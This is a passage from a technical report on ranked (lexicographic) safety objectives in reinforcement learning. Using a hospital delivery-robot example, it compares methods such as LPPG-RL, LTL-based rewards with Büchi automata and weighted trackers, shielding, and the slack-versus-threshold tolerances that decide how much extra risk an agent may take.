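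| Method | Staying on the map (best 100) | Avoiding the obstacle (best 0) | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection with thresholds | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| PPO with several timescales | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The first three methods scored higher on the goal because they cut through the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues explain that the obstacle objective reached its threshold early in training, so training then focused on the goal and the agents never found the narrow way around. In a version with two goals, the method without subproblem exploration also reversed the ranking, scoring 199 on the more important goal and 604 on the other. The full method scored 587 and 459.

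The ranking of methods in the table also depends on which scores count as equal. Under a strict lexicographic comparison, every other method beats LPPG-RL, because 100 is better than 98 on the highest-ranked objective. Qiu and colleagues count both scores as meeting the requirement and attribute the gap to random exploration remaining at the end of training. That is reasonable, but it adds a tolerance to the comparison, even though the algorithm sets its own slack to zero.

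The same thing happened when they trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, walk forward second and save energy third. The ranked agent walked much better than an agent trained with PPO on the usual weighted sum, scoring 108 instead of 62, and had a lower energy cost. On staying upright, its top priority, it scored 543 compared with 571 for PPO. That difference is small relative to the spread between seeds, but the ranking didn't improve performance on the top priority.

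Their convergence theorem guarantees that no objective gets worse if the step size is below a bound proportional to the slope of each objective along the update. When reward and safety conflict, the projected direction runs exactly along the edge of what is permitted, where the slope of safety is zero. The bound is then also zero, so the theorem doesn't cover any positive step size. The cone method avoids this by requiring a positive slope, but it adds a parameter, Δ, that the user must choose.

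### Safety while the agent is still learning

None of these convergence results guarantees that the agent obeys the rule during training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their algorithms learn a policy that is safe in the limit. The filtered method depends on unsafe actions, because it converges only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their exploration rule lets the probability of a random action fall to zero but requires the probabilities to add up to infinity. If each random action has some fixed chance of causing an avoidable violation, the expected number of such violations grows without limit, although they become rarer.

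If the delivery robot chooses routes at random, its average risk of contaminating the ward is about 0.020 per run, so a thousand runs would contaminate it about 20 times, twice as often as X would. In environments with worse options than Z, exploration does more harm. Policy-gradient agents also learn from their mistakes. The LPPG-RL agent was still crossing the obstacle and leaving the map after 10,000 steps, and found routes around the obstacle between 30,000 and 80,000 steps.

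The agent can avoid new violations by learning from recorded runs instead. LexiSafe does this with two updates in each training step, one that lowers the expected cost and one that raises the reward. It also keeps the policy close to the one that produced the recordings, because the data contain little information about untried actions. Yang and colleagues use the same network for both updates, so training on reward could erase what it has learned about safety. To prevent this, they add a multiplier that rises when the cost exceeds a limit κ. The designer chooses κ, so the reward update is subject to an ordinary cost budget. A hospital that wants strict precedence for safety would still have to set κ to the lowest cost that the data allow.

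Another approach puts a separate safeguard between the agent and the world. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites work by Krasowski and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, and projection changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action. Any of these can put safety first while the policy is still learning.

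The safeguard must identify unsafe actions, and some versions use a learned model, which can be wrong. The safeguard can easily enforce a rule about conduct, such as passing the bins at walking pace, because the hospital can cap the motor speed near the bins. To enforce the rule about contamination, the safeguard would have to block routes Y and Z at the start of each run, and the hospital could program that only if it already knew which routes were riskier.

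## Ranking rules written in temporal logic

Each of the delivery robot's runs ends at the ward door, so the hospital can check afterwards whether the robot broke the waste rule. A robot that patrols the building day and night has a run that never ends, and some of its rules, such as returning to the charger again and again, apply to its behaviour over all time. A designer can write such rules as temporal logic formulas, rank them and train an agent on the ranking with ordinary Q-learning.

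### Formulas about endless runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite sequences of steps. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such statements, credits it to Pnueli (1977). A formula starts from labels that are true or false at each step, such as "danger" when the robot is on a dangerous field, or "1" when it is in room 1. It combines them using "not" (written ¬), "and", "or" and operators for time. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "now or at some later step".

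| Formula | Meaning | When a finite part of the run settles it |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬danger | The robot never enters danger | As soon as it enters danger |
| F charge | The robot reaches the charger at least once | As soon as it reaches the charger |
| G F 1 | The robot visits room 1 again and again | Never |
| F G wing | The robot eventually stays in the wing for good | Never |

The waste rule becomes G (waste → G ¬ward), which means that whenever the robot touches waste, it stays out of the ward from then on.

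*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a safety formula as one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. G ¬danger and the waste rule are safety formulas, and a cost of 1 at the violation expresses them exactly. G F 1 is not a safety formula because, however long a robot has stayed away from room 1, it can still go there later, so there is no step at which to assign a cost.

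A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite runs. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton for G F 1 needs only one state. Every step leads back to it, and a step is accepting if the robot is in room 1. The automaton for G ¬danger has two states, intact and broken. Every safe step in the intact state is accepting. Danger leads to the broken state, where no step is accepting.

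Some formulas require a guess. For F G wing, the automaton has to switch at some point into a mode that assumes the robot has entered the wing for the last time, and the run fails if the robot leaves again. The agent makes this guess through an extra action that moves the automaton but not the robot. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) uses only automata for which an agent can guess well without knowing the future. Every omega-regular objective, including every LTL formula, has such an automaton.

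As with the waste rule, the designer adds the automaton's state to the robot's state to form a larger MDP called the product. If the product is finite, then under any policy the robot eventually settles, with probability one, in a set of states that it can stay in for ever. The probability that a formula holds is therefore the probability that the robot reaches and stays in a set where it keeps taking accepting transitions.

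### Ranking the formulas

Hahn and colleagues apply the nested sets of policies to a ranked list of formulas. The best policy maximises the probability of satisfying the first formula, then, among the policies that remain, the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. The designer chooses where to put the safety rule in the list, and it need not come first.

This problem always has a best policy that is deterministic and uses finite memory. The robot that earned a point for each step it put off charging had no best policy, but if the lower objective is also a formula, the robot gains nothing by delaying.

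### One reward for the whole list

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) came first, with a reward for a single formula. It reduced satisfying the formula to reaching a target. Each accepting transition ends the run with a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number just below 1 that the designer chooses. Otherwise the run continues as usual.

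With ζ = 0.99, a robot that keeps returning to room 1 forever is certain to receive the reward eventually. A robot that visits room 1 three times and then gets stuck receives it with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, even though it violates the formula. The expected reward therefore slightly overstates the probability that the formula holds, and the error shrinks as ζ approaches 1.

With several formulas, rewarding each accepting transition separately would give the wrong totals. Suppose the robot always stays out of danger and charges every 20 steps, which satisfies both formulas. Every step is accepting for G ¬danger, so the run would usually end on a step without charging and earn only the safety reward.

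In their 2021 paper, Hahn and colleagues solve this with a tracker that has one bit for each formula. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when its formula's automaton takes an accepting transition. The agent can then "cash in", which resets all bits to 0 and ends the run with probability 1 − ζ. If the run ends, the agent receives the total weight of the formulas whose bits were 1. The cash-in is automatic if every bit would be 1. If safety has a weight of 5 and charging a weight of 1, a robot that cashes in only after charging receives 6 when the run ends, while one that cashes in at every step receives 5 in 19 cases out of 20. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to wait until it has made progress on every formula it can keep satisfying.

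The tracker also lets the robot remember where it has been. The automata for G F 1 and G F charge have one state each, so without the tracker the product doesn't record which places the robot has visited. A deterministic policy would then turn the same way at a junction every time, and might visit room 1 forever without charging. With the tracker, the robot can head for whichever place it has not visited since the last cash-in.

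### How large the weights must be

The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on lower formulas can make up for a loss on a higher one. Let p_min be the smallest non-zero difference between the probabilities that any two deterministic policies on the product give to the same formula. Such a smallest difference exists in any finite product. Hahn and colleagues set the lowest weight to 1 and require, for every other formula,

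fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/p_min) · fᵢ₊₁

To see why this is enough, take two policies whose probabilities first differ on formula i. On that formula, the better policy gains at least p_min · fᵢ. On the formulas below, it can lose at most fᵢ₊₁ + fᵢ₊₂ + … + fₖ, because a probability can't fall by more than 1. By the rule,

p_min · fᵢ ≥ p_min · fᵢ₊₁ + fᵢ₊₁

The second term on the right covers the largest possible loss on formula i + 1. The first term, p_min · fᵢ₊₁, is left to cover losses on the later formulas, and we apply the same step to it. After the last formula, the better policy is still ahead by at least p_min · fₖ = p_min.

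| Smallest gap p_min | Factor between neighbouring weights | Weights for three formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 25, 5, 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,002,001, 1,001, 1 |

With a gap of 0.25, the closest possible case compares a policy with probabilities 0.75, 0 and 0 with one that has 0.5, 1 and 1. Their totals are 18.75 and 18.5, so the policy that does better on the first formula scores 0.25 higher.

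This is a version of the penalty bound Δ/δ, where Δ was the largest difference in task reward and δ the smallest difference in risk. Δ is easier to know for formulas, because probabilities never differ by more than 1. Finite weights can therefore reproduce the ranking whenever the product is finite and the designer has a lower bound on p_min. Randomized policies can differ by less than p_min, but they can't score higher than the best deterministic policy, so the optimum is still correct even if some of them are ranked in the wrong order.

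The lower bound is hard to obtain. If two policies differ only at a junction that the robot reaches in one run in a thousand, and the choice there changes the risk by 0.001, their overall risks differ by one in a million. The factor is then 1,000,001, and with three formulas the top weight must be about a trillion.

### Why small errors matter

Estimating the probability of each formula separately and comparing the estimates in order, without weights, would be unreliable. The rewards overstate the probabilities by amounts that vary from policy to policy, so under a strict comparison even the smallest of these errors could determine which policy ranks higher.

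Suppose two policies both satisfy the first formula half the time. In its failed runs, policy A visits room 1 three times before getting stuck, while policy B never visits it. With ζ = 0.99, A appears to satisfy the formula with probability 0.515 and B with probability 0.5. A strict comparison therefore chooses A, even if B always satisfies the second formula and A never does. In that case, weights of 5 and 1 give A a score of about 2.57 and B a score of 3.5, which correctly ranks B higher.

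The weights only protect against errors up to a certain size, because they magnify the errors too. If each probability is overstated by at most ε, the total can be wrong by ε times the sum of the weights. Hahn and colleagues show that the best policy is sure to score highest if

(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) · ε < p_min

They also bound the error by ε ≤ (1 − ζ) · E, where E is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any deterministic policy on the product takes before it settles permanently. If the gap is 0.25 and the weights are 25, 5 and 1, ε must be below about 0.008. Unnecessarily large weights make the condition stricter.

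Without a smallest gap, no finite weights or degree of accuracy would be enough, because two policies could always differ on the first formula by less than the error. The comparison would then depend on how each policy happened to fail.

### Three rankings on the same grid

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four rows and seven columns. The robot starts in the middle of the bottom row. Whenever there is room, each move takes it one field or two, with equal probability. It has three objectives:

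- The task is to visit fields 1 and 2 again and again, or fields 3 and 4 again and again.
- The safety rule is G ¬danger, for several dangerous fields that separate parts of the grid.
- The charging objective is to reach a charging field at least once.

The journal version, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, adds a run in which the task comes first and the other two objectives share second place with equal weights. The learned policies satisfied the objectives with these probabilities:

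| Ranking | Task | Safety | Charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, safety, charging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Safety, task, charging | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Task, then safety and charging equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When safety ranks first, the robot drives up its column and tries to cross to the right along the top row. Half the time it lands on a field where the only safe move is into the wall, so it drives into the wall forever and achieves nothing. The other half of the time it gets across and patrols fields 3 and 4.

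With the task first, the robot takes the same route but continues past that field. Half of those attempts end in danger, which gives the overall risk of 0.25. The robot reaches a charging field only in these runs. Once it has entered danger, G ¬danger is permanently violated, so the rule no longer restrains the robot, and it crosses danger freely on its way to charge. A designer who wants the robot to stay careful after a violation has to add another formula or use a cost that counts every violation.

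If safety and charging have equal weights, the robot goes to the lower-left corner instead. This lowers its probability of staying safe by 0.25 and raises its probability of charging by 0.75, a trade that ranking safety above charging would rule out.

*Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) confirms the first two rows of the table. Its algorithm computes the exact probabilities when the environment is known, and it returned the same values in under a second. The learning method took 44 seconds with the task first and 24 seconds with safety first. On a larger drone problem with 11,448 states, learning was faster, taking 213 seconds compared with 1,367 for the exact algorithm. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the learning method offers no guarantee unless something ensures that its parameters are suitable.

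### Checking the settings

For the run with the task first, Hahn and colleagues used weights of 400, 20 and 1, with ζ = 0.9. The factor of 20 is enough for any gap down to about 0.053, including the gap of 0.25 here. But the weights add up to 421, so the accuracy condition requires the error to stay below 0.25/421, or about 0.0006. With ζ = 0.9, the bound on the error is 0.1 × E, which is below 0.0006 only if policies average less than one accepting transition per 170 or so runs before they settle. If E were 1, ζ would have to be above 0.9994. The grid may also contain policies that differ by less than 0.25, which would make the condition stricter.

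Learning succeeded anyway, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The error bound accounts for policies that cash in constantly before they settle, but these policies earn little. At the start of a run, only the safety bit is set, and cashing in gives a 10% chance of ending the run with 20 points. The same run is worth about 415 points if the robot waits.

A smaller error remains. A robot that has entered danger can still hold a safety bit from an earlier step and use it to collect a reward once, worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. The ranked policy would lead the lower-left route by 4.25 points if all rewards were correct, but these leftover bits reduce its lead to 3.75. The ranked policy still scores higher, but this calculation requires knowing the grid, so a designer can't do it in advance for an unknown environment.

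Raising ζ is the obvious precaution, but it slows learning. At ζ = 0.9994, a run takes about 1,700 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. Q-learning also needs a discount factor γ, because its updates are not guaranteed to converge on the undiscounted problem. Hahn and colleagues recommend setting γ much closer to 1 than ζ, for example at 1 − (1 − ζ)², which is about 0.9999996 for ζ = 0.9994.

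A lower discount factor again lets the robot trade safety for speed. The experiments used γ = 0.999, so ten additional steps reduce the final reward by about 1%. For a reward of about 415 points, that is about 4 points, the same as a change of 0.2 in the probability of staying safe at a weight of 20. A robot that ranks the task first could therefore accept a substantial risk to finish a little sooner, although speed is not in the ranking.

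The product also grows quickly. The 28 fields of the grid become 3,584 combined states, and a puzzle with 19 states and seven formulas has more than five million combined states. The program builds only the states that the agent visits, so the puzzle still took less than four seconds. Learning time depended more on how hard the right behaviour was to find. In a simulated computer network with only 809 states, where the agent had to discover a long sequence of actions, one of the two rankings took 192 seconds and 700,000 episodes. Hahn and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand for each problem.

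### When endless runs make the ranking all or nothing

On a smaller four-by-four grid, the task was to visit all four numbered fields again and again, and no route to them was entirely safe. When the task ranked above safety, the learned policy completed the task with probability 1 and stayed safe with probability 0. Ranking safety first reversed these probabilities.

This happens because the robot repeats the same gamble forever. The delivery robot has the same problem if the hospital treats the robot's whole working life as one run. Every route past the bins has a contamination risk of at least 0.010 per delivery, so the chance of a thousand deliveries without contamination is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, and the chance over an endless series is zero. If "never contaminate the ward" comes first, the robot stops delivering. If "deliver again and again" comes first, every route is certain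 to violate the safety rule eventually, so the rule ranks X and Z equally.

The designer can avoid this by ending each run at the ward door, as in the original example, or by replacing the formula with a cost that counts contaminations per delivery. On a five-by-five grid with enough room to avoid danger, the learned policy satisfied all three formulas with probability 1, and their order made no difference.

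### Adding a task reward below the formulas

A temporal logic formula can require deliveries, but it can't express a preference for 90 points over 55. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) ranks a safety formula first, any LTL formula second and discounted reward third.

The agent learns a separate table of Q-values for each rule and filters its actions as in the method of Skalse and colleagues. In the safety table, every safe step earns a small reward r, and the discount factor is 1 − r. The return is about 1 for a run that stays safe forever and about 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ for one that breaks the rule after n steps. With the experiment's value of r = 0.0001, a violation after 100 steps gives a return of 0.01, but one after 10,000 steps gives 0.63. Later violations are penalised less, so r must be small enough that 1/r steps is much longer than the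 time in which violations may happen.

Filtering actions isn't enough for a formula like G F b, because an action can preserve the highest possible chance of visiting b again and again without ever taking the robot there. The problem is worse if the robot earns reward only away from b, because then no policy is best, as in the example where the robot could always put off charging.

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore aim for a reward close to the best possible. With a small probability v, the agent picks at random among the actions that pass the filters for both formulas, and otherwise it takes the one with the most reward. The random choices ensure that it keeps returning to b, and the loss of reward approaches zero as v does. With v = 0.05, the agent in their experiment earned about 85 of a possible 88 from the point where it reached the rewarding cell.

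The same experiment shows why the rule and the task have to be separate objectives. On a five-by-six grid, moves go sideways one time in five. The agent has to reach the right-hand side, stay there and keep visiting one cell. The safety rule forbids it to spend two steps in a row in a particular doorway. It can cross through the doorway or between two groups of cells that trap it for good:

| Way across | Safety rule holds | Task succeeds | Both hold |
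|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doorway | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Between the traps | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The ranked agent learned to go between the traps. An agent trained on the single formula "safety and task" would choose the doorway, because 0.8 is more than 0.64. Joining the formulas with "and" makes a broken rule and an unfinished task equally bad, so the agent accepts a 20% risk of breaking the rule to avoid a 36% risk of not finishing the task. A designer who writes the whole specification as one formula therefore loses the priority of safety, even though nothing in the formula looks wrong.

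The two methods can work together. Hahn and colleagues (2023) explain that separate tables can't handle several formulas that require remembering which one is due next. Their tracker provides that memory. A designer can combine all the formulas into one weighted reward and rank it above the task reward using Bozkurt and colleagues' filters.

### Average reward for a robot that never restarts

Both methods assume that training occasionally returns the agent to a starting state. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and rank one formula above the average reward per step in a single, uninterrupted run.

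Their smallest example has two states. One has the label a and gives no reward, and staying in the other gives a reward of 1 per step. The formula G F a requires the agent to visit a infinitely often. An agent that collects rewards for k steps, visits a, and returns has an average reward of k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198. If the agent increases k after each visit, the average approaches 1 and the visits never stop, so a best policy exists, unlike under discounting. But this policy needs unlimited memory because k keeps growing, and a policy with finite memory can only come close to an average of 1 while satisfying the formula.

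Kazemi and colleagues train such policies with one additional bit. On each step, the bit switches on with a small probability β, and the agent then receives less reward on every step until it takes an accepting transition. The agent therefore spends most of its time pursuing the reward but occasionally has to make progress on the formula. With a smaller β, it loses less reward. On all seven test problems, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 and had an average reward within about 0.1 of the best possible.

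The method covers only formulas that no finite part of a run can violate, such as G F charge. A finite part of a run can violate a rule like G ¬danger, so a hospital can use the method to rank charging above deliveries but not to rank the waste rule above them.

### Ranked objectives against an opponent

An MDP has fixed probabilities for everything outside the agent's control. A stochastic game is a more cautious model if people may get in the robot's way on purpose, or if the designer doesn't trust the probabilities. It is an MDP in which an opponent chooses the action in some of the states. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which the player has a ranked list of objectives, each to reach or avoid certain states. The player wants to guarantee the best probabilities of meeting these objectives whatever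 the opponent does, with higher-ranked objectives taking priority.

Their algorithm deletes actions one objective at a time, as in the proof for lexicographic MDPs. In their example, the player's first priority is to reach a target and its second is to avoid a forbidden set of states. At the decisive state it has three options. Two of them lead to the target with probability 1/2, but one always enters the forbidden set and the other avoids it with probability 1/4. The third goes back to an earlier state, from which the game returns to the decisive one.

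The deletion step doesn't remove the option of going back, because a player who goes back still has a 1/2 chance of reaching the target. A player who goes back forever meets the second objective by never entering the forbidden set, but never reaches the target, just as the waiting robot never charges. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore replace the avoidance objective with one of reaching particular states, which have different values.

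They prove that in games with strictly ranked objectives, the player has a best deterministic strategy that needs to remember only which objectives have already been met or missed. The result is the same whether the player or the opponent commits to a strategy first. Without a ranking, that order can matter, and even when the objectives only involve reaching targets, it was an open question in 2023 whether any algorithm could solve these games exactly. A strict ranking makes them easier because solving for one objective leaves an ordinary single-objective game for the next. In the experiments, solving a game with 1.4 million states and three objectives took 281 seconds.

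The 2023 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues extends the approach to all omega-regular objectives, but only for MDPs. A robot alone in a part of the building can stay there and visit every room as often as it likes, so all states in that part have the same value. If an opponent is there too, the robot may be able to keep patrolling from some rooms but not others. Chatterjee and colleagues leave the ranked version of that problem open.

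## Setting the tolerance, and the trade-offs it allows

A robot that learns each route's risk by driving never gets exactly equal estimates for two routes. Under a strict comparison, estimation errors therefore decide between W and X, and raising X's reward, even to 5,500, would not make the robot choose it more often. If the errors favour each route equally often, the robot earns 47.5 per run on average instead of the 55 it would earn by always taking X.

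A learner therefore needs a tolerance, but a tolerance wide enough to hide estimation errors can also hide real differences in risk. Some designers want it to. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds a margin δ to its norm-following agent in reply to the criticism that strict selection is too rigid. Its example has three actions:

| Action | Value for avoiding violations | Value for reward |
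|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |
| b | −1 | 20 |

Strict selection chooses *a*. A margin of 0.5 admits *c*, and a margin of 1.5 admits *b*. The paper leaves the choice of δ to an expert, who must use one number to account for both the error in the estimates, which depends on the training data, and the acceptable extra risk, which depends on the people affected.

### Thresholds and slacks

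A designer can state a tolerance in three ways:

| Form | What the designer fixes | Example for the waste rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A level beyond which improvement no longer counts | 12 contaminations per thousand runs is good enough |
| Slack on the whole policy | The permitted loss from the best attainable total | At most 2 per thousand more than the safest policy |
| Slack on each action | The permitted loss from the best action in the current state | No single choice may add more than 2 per thousand |

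Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference between a threshold and a slack with a journey. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack.

In the four-route example, a threshold of 0.012 and a slack of 0.002 on the whole policy permit the same risk, because R\* is 0.010. They separate when the corner by the bins becomes safer or more dangerous:

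| Corner by the bins | Threshold of 0.012 | Slack of 0.002 on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | Y 97.4%, Z 2.6% (risk 0.012) | Y 97.4%, Z 2.6% (risk 0.012) |
| Every risk halved | Y 67%, Z 33% (risk 0.012) | Y 92%, Z 8% (risk 0.007) |
| Every risk doubled | Always X (risk 0.020) | Always Y (risk 0.022) |

When a corner is safer, the threshold lets the robot use all of the added safety to make more deliveries. In the more dangerous corner, no route has a risk as low as 0.012, so the robot minimises risk. The slack lets the robot exceed the minimum risk by the same 0.002 in every case.

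The proportional slack that Skalse and colleagues allow scales with the best value. With a slack of 20% of R\*, the robot would choose the same mixture of Y and Z in all three rows. If some route were perfectly safe, though, the best value and the slack would both be zero, and estimation errors would again decide between equally safe routes. Skalse and colleagues also mention storing the values as low-precision numbers, so that rounding creates the ties. However, rounding to three decimals would make 0.0104 and 0.0106 different but 0.0096 and 0.0104 equal, even though the second pair is further apart.

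Tercan (2022), in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes a heuristic from multi-agent work, where there were too many thresholds to set by hand. The heuristic sets each threshold at 90% of the highest value reached so far in training. This doesn't work directly for a safety rule, whose values are negative. The best route has a value of −0.010, and 90% of that is −0.009, which no route reaches. The equivalent for a cost would be 110% of the lowest risk so far. That threshold still depends on the best policy found in training, so an agent that discovers neither W nor X measures its tolerance from Y.

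### A single decision

The choice of route is one decision per run, so a slack on each action and a slack on the whole policy can be compared directly:

| Tolerance | Slack on each action | Slack on the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | X: risk 0.010, reward 55 | Half X, half Y: risk 0.0105, reward 72.5 |
| 0.002 | Y: risk 0.011, reward 90 | Y 97.4%, Z 2.6%: risk 0.012, reward 90.3 |
| 0.010 | Y: risk 0.011, reward 90 | Y 77%, Z 23%: risk 0.020, reward 92.3 |
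| 0.045 | Z: risk 0.050, reward 100 | Z: risk 0.050, reward 100 |

The right-hand column shows what a cost budget of R\* plus the tolerance would give. A slack on the whole policy is therefore a budget that starts from the best attainable level instead of from zero, and the robot uses it up in the same way, by randomizing. Miura and colleagues give a smaller example with two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, while the lower path costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which reduces the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

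A slack on each action is stricter here, because an action either passes the filter or fails it. With a slack of 0.0005, the robot behaves exactly as under the strict ranking, since no route has a risk between 0.010 and 0.0105. With a slack of 0.002, it uses only half of the permitted loss. The table shows that the first 0.001 of extra risk adds 35 points and the second adds about a quarter of a point, so a hospital that accepts the first has little reason to accept the second.

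### Many decisions

The comparison reverses when a run contains many decisions. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor of 100 steps. At each step, it can take a shortcut that saves some time but adds 0.001 to the expected cost, or stay on the marked path, which adds no cost. The designer sets a tolerance of 0.001 for each action.

The filter ignores the cost already incurred. At every step the marked path has a Q₁ of 0 and the shortcut has a Q₁ of −0.001, so both pass and the robot takes the shortcut for its reward. It takes all 100 shortcuts, and its expected cost is 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance. Discounted at γ = 0.99, the total is 0.063. A slack of 0.001 on the whole policy would have allowed one shortcut per run.

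The tolerance on each action thus renews at every decision, and Skalse and colleagues work out how much harm this can do. Once the estimates have converged, every action that passes the filter is at most τ worse on the first objective than the best action in its state. The first action can lose τ, the next γτ, the one after that γ²τ, and these add up to τ/(1 − γ). With π\* for a lexicographically optimal policy and πₜ for the agent's policy at training step t, their result is

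J₁(π\*) − J₁(πₜ) ≤ τ/(1 − γ), up to an error that vanishes as training continues

The result applies without any knowledge of the environment, whereas their guarantee of exact convergence requires a tolerance smaller than a gap that the designer usually can't know. The result is also tight. In an MDP with a single state and two actions, one that earns τ at every step and one that earns nothing, the values of the two actions always differ by exactly τ. An agent with that tolerance may therefore choose the worse action forever and lose τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ when γ = 0.99. The loss in the corridor is smaller, 63τ, only because the corridor ends after 100 steps.

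When a risk is not discounted, γ is 1 and the formula gives no limit. If every run ends within H steps, the same addition still limits the loss to H × τ. For the corridor, this limit is 0.1, which is exactly the loss the robot incurs.

### Where the guarantee stops

Skalse and colleagues prove the same bound for the second objective, so it covers one safety rule and one task reward, but it does not extend to a third objective. Suppose the hospital ranks contamination first, blocking the fire door second and deliveries third, and adds a fifth route, V. V has a contamination risk of 0.011, blocks the door with probability 0.015 and earns no reward.

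With a tolerance of 0.0005, only W and X pass the contamination filter. W blocks the door less often (0.020 against 0.030), so the robot takes W and earns 40. With a tolerance of 0.002, V and Y pass as well. V blocks the door less often than every other remaining route by more than the tolerance, so the robot takes V and earns nothing. It would still take V if V lost 1,000 points per run. A small increase in the tolerance on the highest-priority rule can therefore reduce the lowest-priority objective by any amount.

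The policy may also fail to settle. If the gap between two actions exactly equals the tolerance, tiny changes in the estimates keep moving the worse action in and out of the permitted set. Skalse and colleagues expect this to be rare, but it happens in the four-route example when the tolerance is 0.001, the gap between X and Y. The robot could then alternate between earning 55 and earning 90 for as long as it keeps learning. Designers tend to choose round numbers for both costs and tolerances, which makes such exact matches more likely.

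### Relaxed rankings as a series of constrained problems

Wray and colleagues introduced slack into lexicographic MDPs partly so that it could differ from place to place. In their manufacturing example, a plant might put quality first with no slack in critical stages, and elsewhere put cost first with some slack for time and quality. The designer states a total permitted loss δ for an objective, and the planner converts it into a slack for each action:

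η = (1 − γ) · δ

This is the bound of Skalse and colleagues, solved for η. If every action loses at most η, the total loss is at most η/(1 − γ), which is δ. Wray and colleagues call this a worst-case guarantee, since it assumes the agent picks the worst permitted action in every state, and they allow designers to relax it.

The guarantee can leave most of the slack unused. Suppose the hospital accepts a total cost of 0.01 in the corridor, which would pay for ten shortcuts. With γ = 0.99, η is 0.0001, and no shortcut passes:

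| Rule in the corridor | Shortcuts taken | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.001 on each action | 100 | 0.1 |
| Total slack of 0.01, converted to 0.0001 on each action | 0 | 0 |
| Total slack of 0.01 on the whole policy | 10 | 0.01 |

Tercan and Prabhu think that slacks small enough to preserve the guarantee are generally too tight to express what a user wants. They report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein reached a similar view in 2015 and found that slacks larger than the bound allows can still be useful in practice. According to Miura and colleagues, the per-action method can produce policies that are arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack.

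The series of CMDPs that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein solve avoids the conversion, because each limit applies to the whole policy. Take contamination with a slack of 0.002, then the fire door with a slack of 0.001, then reward, on the original four routes:

1. The planner minimises contamination alone. The minimum is 0.010, so the limit becomes 0.012.
2. It minimises blocking the door within that limit. The best policy takes W on 95% of runs and Z, which never blocks the door, on 5%. The probability of blocking it is 0.019, so that limit becomes 0.020.
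3. It maximises reward within both limits. The result takes W on about 86% of runs, Y on 9% and Z on 5%, and earns 47.6 points per run.

Under the strict ranking, the robot would always take W and earn 40. Under the relaxed policy, it contaminates the ward 12 times per thousand runs instead of 10, still blocks the door 20 times, and earns 7.6 points more. Most of the extra contamination comes from Z, which the robot needs to take to make up for the doors it blocks when it takes Y.

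The slack has to be larger than the planner's error. If the slack is 0.002 and the planner underestimates the lowest attainable contamination risk by more than that, no policy satisfies the limit in the second step.

*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints (2022)* represents both formulations in one model, the topological MDP, where objectives are linked by arrows that carry slacks, which the paper also calls budgets. If the arrows form a chain, the model is a lexicographic MDP. If several objectives each point directly to the last one, it is a CMDP. With one safety rule and one reward, there is only one arrow, so the two structures are the same. For the hospital's waste rule alone, a ranking with slack and a budget therefore differ only in where the limit comes from, but once there is a second rule, the order also matters.

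### Recent methods that relax from the safe side

You can't always tell from a method's name which tolerance it uses. Yang and colleagues describe safety in LexiSafe as a non-negotiable priority, but the cost limit κ on its reward updates is what this report calls a threshold. If the lowest cost achievable with the recorded data is 2 and the designer sets κ to 10, the reward updates may add up to 8 units of avoidable cost.

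*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control (2026)* deliberately lowers the probability of success to a chosen level. It trains a simulated vehicle to reach a target while avoiding unsafe areas, with a required success probability of α over the whole run. Training a policy directly on this requirement is difficult because the agent receives the safety reward only at the end of a successful run. The method therefore first trains for a high probability of success from any starting point, and in its final step adjusts a weight λ until the probability falls to about α.

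The routes it learned were more cautious than those of the paper's own planning method, possibly because training approached the compromise from the safest policy. For a safety rule, it is better to err toward caution. If training stops early, an agent that started from the safest policy will be too cautious, whereas one that started with a low penalty on risk and raised it is likely to be not safe enough.

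### Choosing the number

A designer who uses a filter on actions can derive its tolerance from the loss that the staff would accept:

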